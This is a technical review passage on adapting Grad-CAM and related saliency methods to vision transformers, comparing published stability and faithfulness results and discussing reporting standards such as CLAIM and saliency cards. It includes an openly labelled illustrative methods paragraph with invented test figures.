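Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50, a ninetyfold difference that exaggerates the gap for a typical image. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the mean on the ViT was 18.1 but the median was only 2.03. One image scored 523, and 12 produced constant maps. The median on ResNet-50 was again 0.19, so Grad-CAM++ was usually about ten times less stable on the ViT.

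Nishankar and colleagues blame the second and third derivatives in the original Grad-CAM++ formula, which they expect to cancel out when every token attends to every other token. But most implementations use only first derivatives, and their coefficient $\beta = 1/(2 + Sg)$ suggests a simpler cause. Here $g$ is a positive gradient and $S$ is the sum of the channel's activations. ResNet-50's last feature maps come from a ReLU, so $S$ is never negative and $\beta$ stays between 0 and ½. A ViT's normalised tokens can be negative, so $S$ can be too. If $S = -40$, raising $g$ from 0.049 to 0.051 changes $\beta$ from 25 to $-25$, so a tiny change in the image can reverse the channel's weight.

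Swin's last tokens can be negative too, but Swin averages them over 49 positions before classifying. The averaging makes each gradient small and should keep $\beta$ close to ½, which fits Swin's stable results.

The repeated test also raises doubts about plain Grad-CAM's result on the ViT. The main table gives a max-sensitivity of 1.94 using the pytorch-grad-cam library, while the repeat gives a mean of 0.27 using a short reimplementation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the target layer, yet they name the same layer for both. The smaller set of images may also have contributed.

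The difference affects how the architectures compare. In the main table, Grad-CAM is seven times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, but in the repeat it is slightly more stable on the ViT (0.27 compared with 0.32). Grad-CAM++ is unstable on the ViT in both.

### Grad-CAM on wafer maps

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested faithfulness more directly. They trained four models to classify defects in wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed inspection. They hypothesized that a heatmap is more faithful if it comes from operations the model uses to decide, such as the attention weights of a ViT. They therefore used attention rollout for the ViT and Grad-CAM for the other models, then added Grad-CAM on the ViT as a control.

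They also ran RISE on all four models. RISE treats the model as a black box. It covers random parts of the image, here 4,000 times, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model gives the class for that masked image. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better, for one training run per model.

| Model and heatmap | Removed pixels set to zero | Random order, set to zero | RISE on the same model, set to zero | Removed pixels blurred |
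|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.093 | No result |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM was close to random on the ViT, hardly better on the CNNs, and worse than random on DenseNet-121, so the table does not show a failure specific to transformers. Swin, a transformer that keeps a grid of spatial features, scored much closer to the CNNs than to the ViT with rollout. Jia and colleagues conclude that the form in which a model passes information to its classifier matters more than whether it uses attention.

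Low resolution may also explain the poor results on the CNNs and Swin. For these 64×64 images, Swin's last feature map has only 2×2 cells, and standard versions of the two CNNs shrink an image by the same factor. With only four values per map, interpolation determines most of the order in which pixels are removed. On the ResNet, Jia and colleagues saw almost the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. Attention rollout, by contrast, used 256 patches.

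RISE had a different kind of advantage because it builds its map by setting pixels to zero and observing the output, and the deletion test scores the map the same way. Its low scores still show that it found pixels whose removal affects the output.

Blurring the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero changed the ranking of the models. The two CNNs moved ahead of both transformers, and rollout lost its lead. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the natural choice for wafer maps, where it represents the background, and that blurring can leave part of a defect visible. This is a good reason to prefer zeroing, but they give no random baseline for blurring, so it is unclear whether any of the heatmaps did better than chance in that test.

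A second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of industrial products. Here the models were pretrained on ImageNet and only had to tell defective products from good ones. Rollout on the ViT now had the worst (highest) deletion score of the architecture-specific methods, 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on the ResNet, 0.509 on Swin and 0.671 on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM also beat RISE on all three models, where RISE scored 0.886, 0.709 and 0.938 respectively.

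Comparisons of deletion scores between models need caution. If a model gives a blank image an 80% probability of being defective, its deletion score is unlikely to fall far below 0.8, however good the heatmap is. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. On MVTec AD, Grad-CAM does better than RISE in these comparisons for every model that keeps a spatial grid.

Rollout's maps scored poorly on deletion, but they overlapped more with the marked defects than the maps from any other architecture-specific method. A reader judging by eye would probably have preferred them.

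### The layer behind the near-random score

On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from the normalised tokens before attention in the last block. This is the recommended layer in pytorch-grad-cam, and it avoids using the final patch tokens, whose gradients are zero.

Jia and colleagues say only that they targeted the last encoder layer. Their ViT classifies from [CLS], so if they used that layer's output and averaged the gradients over patches, every map would be blank. They do call the Grad-CAM map blank in the caption of their one printed example, and say this is expected for a model that isn't a CNN.

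A blank map ranks all pixels equally, so the order of deletion depends on how the software breaks ties. The score of 0.492 is close to the random baseline of 0.480, which is about what one would expect from such a map. Jia and colleagues report checking for nonzero gradients at the target layers of the two CNNs, but report no such check for the ViT. The score may therefore reflect the choice of layer rather than how Grad-CAM performs on ViTs in general.

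If the Grad-CAM map was blank, that would also undermine their breakdown of rollout's advantage. They attribute about 42% of the advantage to reading attention directly, based on the difference between Grad-CAM's 0.492 and the 0.367 they obtained from the last layer's attention alone. With a blank map, that difference would be between attention and no explanation at all. The comparison between rollout and random order remains valid.

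The diagnosis is uncertain, because one blank example does not prove that all the maps were blank, and code that includes [CLS] in the average would produce a usable map. The details that Wall and colleagues ask authors to report would have been enough to confirm the diagnosis or rule it out.

| Detail | Nishankar and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Jia and colleagues, Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
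| Source tensor | Normalised tokens before attention | Unclear |
| Layer | Last block | Last encoder layer |
| Gradient target | Score of the predicted class before the softmax | The same, in a general description of their Grad-CAM maps |
| Treatment of [CLS] | Left out | Unclear |
| Averaging of gradients | Over patch positions | General CNN formula only |
| Combination of heads | Unnecessary for this tensor | Depends on the tensor |
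| Return to the image | Tokens arranged in a grid | Enlargement described for Grad-CAM in general, no account of the token grid |

By these standards, Nishankar and colleagues describe their main procedure well, but they omit the version of pytorch-grad-cam and don't explain why the results of the repeated stability test differ. Jia and colleagues fully describe their models and the deletion test, but they omit the details of the ViT control experiment that determine whether a map exists.

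The two studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM placed 56% of its energy inside the object masks, which a blank map could not have done. This is evidence that the earlier layer yields a usable map, although localising objects in photographs does not show that the method is faithful on wafers.

### Layers, smoothing and the choice of test

Su and Luo's results offer another check on whether rollout is generally the more faithful choice for a ViT. They removed patches from ImageNet photographs in two orders, lowest score first and highest score first, and subtracted the area under the curve for the second order from that for the first. A higher difference is better. On ViT-B/16, rollout scored 0.269. Two methods that combine attention with gradients scored higher, with 0.369 for the earlier AG-CAM and 0.382 for Su and Luo's own BiCAM. Neither is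 classical Grad-CAM, but the result shows that gradients can improve an attention map on a standard ViT.

When Su and Luo compared settings for BiCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, they measured faithfulness as well as overlap.

| Setting | Overlap with labelled objects | Faithfulness from patch removal |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, temperature 2 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last four layers, temperature 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
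| Last eight layers, temperature 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 layers, temperature 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last eight layers, temperature 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The setting whose maps overlapped most with the objects was not the most faithful one. Raising the temperature from 2 to 3 cut the overlap almost in half but slightly improved faithfulness. An author who chooses a setting by overlap may therefore miss a more faithful one. Using only the last layer was worst on both measures.

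### Sanity checks with random weights

An older test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), checks whether the heatmap depends on what the model has learned. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once, progressively through the layers or in one layer at a time, and compares the heatmaps before and after. In the paper's example, the gradient of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation, as it should. A second test in the paper trains a model on shuffled labels and checks whether its heatmaps differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

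According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or training data. This weakens part of the original case for Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in their tests with people. The finding does not apply to the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, which is made without Guided Backpropagation.

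Later work made these checks harder to interpret. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map in which a handwritten 3 is still visible even though the model was trained on random labels. The method behind the map multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape can remain visible even when the gradients carry no useful information. The paper's modified version of the method removes the digit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

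The randomisation check can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot confirm that a map is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer called HiT, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a map of meaningless noise would also pass if the noise changed with the weights.

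The randomisation check and the deletion test can give conflicting results for the same method. Attention rollout uses only attention weights, so randomising the final classifier leaves its map unchanged, even though the predictions become useless. Yet rollout had the best deletion score of the architecture-specific methods on the wafer maps.

### Chest X-rays and the choice of CAM method

In medical imaging, an influential 2022 benchmark compared heatmaps with radiologists' readings of chest X-rays. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary, all seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, located the relevant findings significantly worse than radiologists did, by margins that varied with the disease. This is a reason not to use heatmaps to outline disease, but it doesn't show whether the saliency method or the model was at fault, because a map scores poorly if it misrepresents a good model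 or if it accurately shows that the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

Elangovan and Ting's own experiment shows how much a conclusion about a model can depend on the method. They trained three CNNs on chest X-rays in two phases and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped between phases. They included only the 2,430 test images that all three models classified correctly in both phases, so changes in the predicted class could not explain changes in the maps.

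| Model | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, which weights each activation by its own gradient, while DenseNet201 had the most stable with Grad-CAM++. A paper that reported only one of these methods could therefore name either model as the more stable. ResNet50V2 came last with both. The experiment covers only one dataset, and high overlap between maps from different training phases is not necessarily good, because a change in the maps may reflect real learning.

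### Which effects researchers have measured

The evidence about Grad-CAM and related methods on transformers varies widely from one choice to the next. The table includes relevant results from earlier in the report.

| Choice | Best evidence on a transformer | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Using eight layers instead of one improved BiCAM's overlap and faithfulness | Measured |
| Gradient target | A softmax target improved the overlap of CLIP's maps with objects (Lin and colleagues) | Measured for localisation |
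| [CLS] or average patch token as the basis of the score | The average patch token gave CLIP's maps a better overlap with objects (Lin and colleagues) | Measured for localisation |
| Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ | Median max-sensitivity of 0.24 compared with 2.03 on ViT-B/16 | Measured for stability |
| Software | Mean max-sensitivity of 1.94 compared with 0.27 on ViT-B/16 | Measured for stability, cause unclear |
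| Source tensor within a block | Maps of one photograph by Wall and colleagues | Illustrated |
| Channel weights from [CLS] or from patches | Maps of the same photograph, and a proof that the patch version can be blank | Illustrated, apart from the blank case |
| Word in the caption | Maps of one image and caption | Illustrated |
| Order of the ReLU and the sum over heads | Arithmetic examples | Possible in principle |

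The choice of source tensor is probably the most important gap, because every author has to make it. Measuring its effect would require running a deletion test with a random baseline on one model and many images, changing only the tensor.

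## What reporting checklists ask for and whether papers comply

The most detailed requirements for a Grad-CAM heatmap on a transformer are those Wall and colleagues recommend at the end of their audit. CLAIM, an established reporting checklist for medical imaging, has only a one-line item on explanations, which doesn't mention the layer or the gradient target. In a 2025 analysis of 421 studies, at least half of those to which the item applied did not meet it. But the 2020 version of CLAIM goes further than the audit on one point by requiring authors to say how they validated the explanation.

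### The audit's recommendations

Wall and colleagues ask for the details needed to recompute a map: the source tensor, the layer, the gradient target, the aggregation, the treatment of attention heads and the mapping back to the image. A paper's claims should also fit the chosen tensor. A cross-attention map, for example, shows which image regions relate to a particular text, so authors should not present it as a general map of what influences the model's output.

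A short description can appear to meet these requirements without doing so. For example, "We used the attention map of the last layer" could refer to attention from [CLS] to the patches, from a word to the patches, or between patches.

Authors who cite an earlier adaptation instead of describing their own procedure should say whether they follow or modify it. If the cited paper leaves a detail open, they should explain how they settled it. They would often need to do this, since the audit lists 8 of the 13 published adaptations as unclear on at least one point. Wall and colleagues accept a link to a software repository only if the layer, target and aggregation are clearly described.

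They advise reviewers to treat "Grad-CAM on a ViT" as a methodological claim and ask for whatever is missing. By their count, only 15% of the audited papers justify their adaptation or follow earlier work that does. However, none of the recommendations requires a test of faithfulness, so authors can defend the fit between map and claim with an argument about the architecture alone.

### Saliency cards and how people choose a method

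Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose documenting the explanation method itself instead of its use in one paper. A saliency card is a short, standardised summary of how a method works and how it performed in published tests. Its ten attributes come from a review of 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations.

| Group | Attribute | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
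| Methodology | Determinism | Does the same input always give the same map? |
| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | How much does the map depend on settings the user chooses? |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | Does the method work without access to the model's internals? |
| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How much computation does a map take? |
| Methodology | Semantic directness | How easy is it to explain what the scores mean? |
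| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Does the map reflect which changes to the input affect the output? |
| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Does the map change with the class it explains? |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Does the map change when the model changes substantially? |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Does the map avoid highlighting unnecessary features? |
| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Does the visual impression match the scores? |

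Hyperparameter dependence can have serious consequences in medicine. For example, the reference image for Integrated Gradients is often completely black. In an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, but with a black reference the method treats them as unimportant.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including researchers, a computational biologist and a radiologist. All eight who had used saliency methods before had chosen them because they were popular in earlier work, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. These eight rarely checked whether a method suited their task. This may help explain why so many papers in the audit cite only the original Grad-CAM paper.

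Participants used the cards to rank the attributes by importance and pick a method within a few minutes. Their priorities often conflicted. The computational biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features, because colleagues had to interpret them by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted to see every relevant feature, since a sparse map might hide a spurious correlation. Boggust and colleagues conclude that no method suits every user. People in the interviews found the cards useful, but the interviews don't show that the cards led them to better methods or fewer wrong conclusions.

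A single saliency card would not work well for Grad-CAM on transformers. Boggust and colleagues write that Grad-CAM requires a CNN, which doesn't help someone using a ViT. A test result for one of the 156 basic maps of a ViT-B/16 may not hold for another, and some of those maps are blank. Each fully specified adaptation would need its own card, and researchers would still have to say which adaptation they used.

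### Which question the map answers

The gradient target also determines what a map explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" and the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may help separate two breeds but be irrelevant to why the model classifies an image as a dog and not a cat.

With Grad-CAM, an author can ask the comparative question by taking the difference between two class scores as the target. If $M^A$ and $M^B$ are the maps for classes $A$ and $B$ before the ReLU, the linearity of gradients gives

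$$M^{A-B} = M^A - M^B$$

A patch that supports both breeds equally gets a value of zero in this map, although it may be bright red in the ordinary map for "husky". Elisha and colleagues classify Grad-CAM as explaining one class without a comparison. That is correct when the target is a class score, but a probability target already compares the class with all the others. Authors could avoid this confusion by stating in words, next to the target, the question the map answers.

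### The explainability item in CLAIM

The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) appeared in March 2020 with 42 items. Item 31 on the 2020 form reads "Methods for explainability or interpretability (e.g., saliency maps), and how they were validated". The current version, which followed a two-round consensus survey completed by 72 panel members, has 44 items. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, shorten the item's title to "Methods for explainability or interpretability".

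The shorter title does not necessarily mean a lower standard, since Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" throughout the checklist. They discourage it because it is ambiguous. In machine learning it often means tuning a model, while doctors may take it to mean checking the model against the truth.

Other parts of CLAIM are also relevant to heatmaps. It has items on software libraries and code availability, and the methods section as a whole should allow a reader to reproduce the study. A strict reviewer could therefore ask for all of the audit's details. But an author who writes only "we used Grad-CAM" could still tick item 31, because its title doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

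### Compliance with the item

In *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), Koçak and colleagues combined item-by-item results from 15 earlier reviews covering 421 studies published between 1997 and 2024. The median study met 68% of the applicable items, but item 31 was one of 11 items with compliance below 50%. True compliance may be even lower, because they counted partly reported items as reported.

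On the other hand, some of the studies that failed the item may not have used an explanation method at all. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies did. Suppose a share $u$ of studies uses an explanation method and a share $r$ of those studies describes it. Compliance then depends on how reviewers treat the rest:

$$\text{compliance} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if they mark the item as not applicable} \\ u\,r & \text{if they mark it as not reported} \end{cases}$$

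If 18.8% of studies use a method and all of them describe it, compliance is 100% when only those studies are counted and 18.8% when every study is counted. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that reviews may have handled applicability differently, since the 2020 checklist had no standard box for it. The 2024 version adds a "not applicable" option, and authors are encouraged to explain why they chose it.

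More than half of the sample (222 of 421) came from a single review of brain tumour studies, so the result may not hold for other areas of radiology. Reporting of item 31 increased over the whole period, but the analysis does not list it among the items with a clear upward trend after CLAIM appeared. The increase may therefore be due more to the spread of explanation methods than to the checklist.

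A good overall checklist score is a poor guide to whether a paper reports an explainability method. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of studies on inflammation around dental implants, found average CLAIM compliance of 73.3%, but only one study reported an explainability method.

Authors' own statements about compliance are not very reliable either. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers. Authors provided a completed CLAIM checklist for 12 of them (10%) and only mentioned following it in 70 (59%). When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were correct.

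Papers do worse on the validation part of the 2020 item. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a review of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one used a formal measure of explanation quality.

### Newer guidelines and what they cover

Radiology now has many reporting guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* covers 16 publications, among them the CLAIM update, CLEAR, RIDGE and PRIME 2.0. FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for trustworthy medical AI, has a category for explainability and, according to *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, sets separate expectations for research tools and tools ready for use. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) addresses how a developer should choose an explanation method for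 a clinical task, a decision that comes before reporting.

None of this is an accepted standard for explanations. As of August 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes the field as lacking a common language for the quality of an explanation, with standardised evaluation frameworks still to come.

The next table compares the audit's recommendations with the attributes on a saliency card and the wording of CLAIM's item 31.

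| Detail | Audit | Saliency card | CLAIM item 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tensor | Yes | Only as a setting of the method | Not named |
| Mapping back to the image | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Gradient target | Yes | Only the effect of changing the class | Not named |
| Aggregation | Yes | Only as a setting of the method | Not named |
| Layer and heads | Yes | Only as a setting of the method | Not named |
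| Fit between map and claim | Yes | Fit between method and task | Not named |
| Test of the explanation | Not required | Published results for the method | Yes, in the 2020 wording |

### A model methods paragraph

The following paragraph for a ViT-B/16 classifier covers every row of that table. The test results in it are invented.

> We used pytorch-grad-cam 1.5.7 to compute Grad-CAM from the normalised tokens that enter attention in the last block of ViT-B/16, because the patch tokens after this step no longer affect the class score. The gradient target was the predicted class's score before the softmax. We removed [CLS], averaged each channel's gradient over the 196 patch tokens and applied a ReLU to the weighted sum over channels (this tensor has no separate heads). We arranged the scores row by row in a 14×14 grid, enlarged it to 224×224 pixels by bilinear interpolation and rescaled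 each map to between 0 and 1. On 1,000 test images, greying out the 20 highest-scoring patches lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.06 for 20 random patches. We therefore treat high scores as a sign of influence on the prediction, not as an outline of the object.

| Phrase | Requirement |
|---|---|
| "normalised tokens that enter attention" | Source tensor |
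| "in the last block", "no separate heads" | Layer and heads |
| "score of the predicted class before the softmax" | Gradient target |
| "averaged the gradient of each channel over the 196 patch tokens", "weighted sum over channels" | Aggregation |
| "removed [CLS]", "row by row in a 14×14 grid", "bilinear interpolation" | Mapping back to the image |
| "a sign of influence on the prediction, not as an outline of the object" | Fit between map and claim |
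| "greying out the 20 highest-scoring patches" | Validation in CLAIM 2020, input sensitivity on a saliency card |
| "pytorch-grad-cam 1.5.7" | Software item in CLAIM |

The first sentence explains only why the authors avoided later tensors, and the support for their claim comes from the test. Because the test greys out parts of the image itself, it also addresses the problem that a late token can contain information from anywhere in the picture. If greying out random patches had lowered the probability just as much, the authors would have had to report that and drop the claim. Most of the other attributes on a saliency card, such as computational efficiency, describe the method in general and don't need repeating in every paper.

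### Page limits, released code and false authority

The model paragraph has only about 150 words, or about 100 without the test, so it takes little space even in a conference paper with a strict page limit where the heatmap is a minor part of the work. When a journal's word limit is too tight, Tejani and colleagues suggest putting a summary in the methods section and the remaining details in a supplement. This works for heatmaps too, as long as the main text still contains the claim and the evidence for it.

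Some authors may prefer to release their code, which shows details they might not think to describe in prose, such as whether they averaged over heads before or after the ReLU. CLAIM already allows this for training settings, which Tejani and colleagues say may be more concise as a short script. A script with fixed software versions could replace most of the middle three sentences of the model paragraph. A link to pytorch-grad-cam would not be enough, because authors choose the layer and target in their own code.

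More seriously, a precise description could make an unfaithful map look trustworthy. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that a plausible but unfaithful heatmap looks just like a faithful one, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust in a model. A completed checklist might add to that trust. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* cautions that, in medical AI generally, a completed reporting checklist is no substitute for a low risk of bias or for testing on outside data.

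Other researchers can only expose a bad map if they know how the authors made it, as the possibly blank maps in the wafer experiment by Jia and colleagues illustrate. But someone also has to test the map, and surveys suggest that few people do. This is a good reason to require a test result along with a description of how the authors made the map, as the 2020 version of CLAIM does. Since Boggust and colleagues found that users need different things from a saliency map, authors should also say what their test measures, not just that the map passed.
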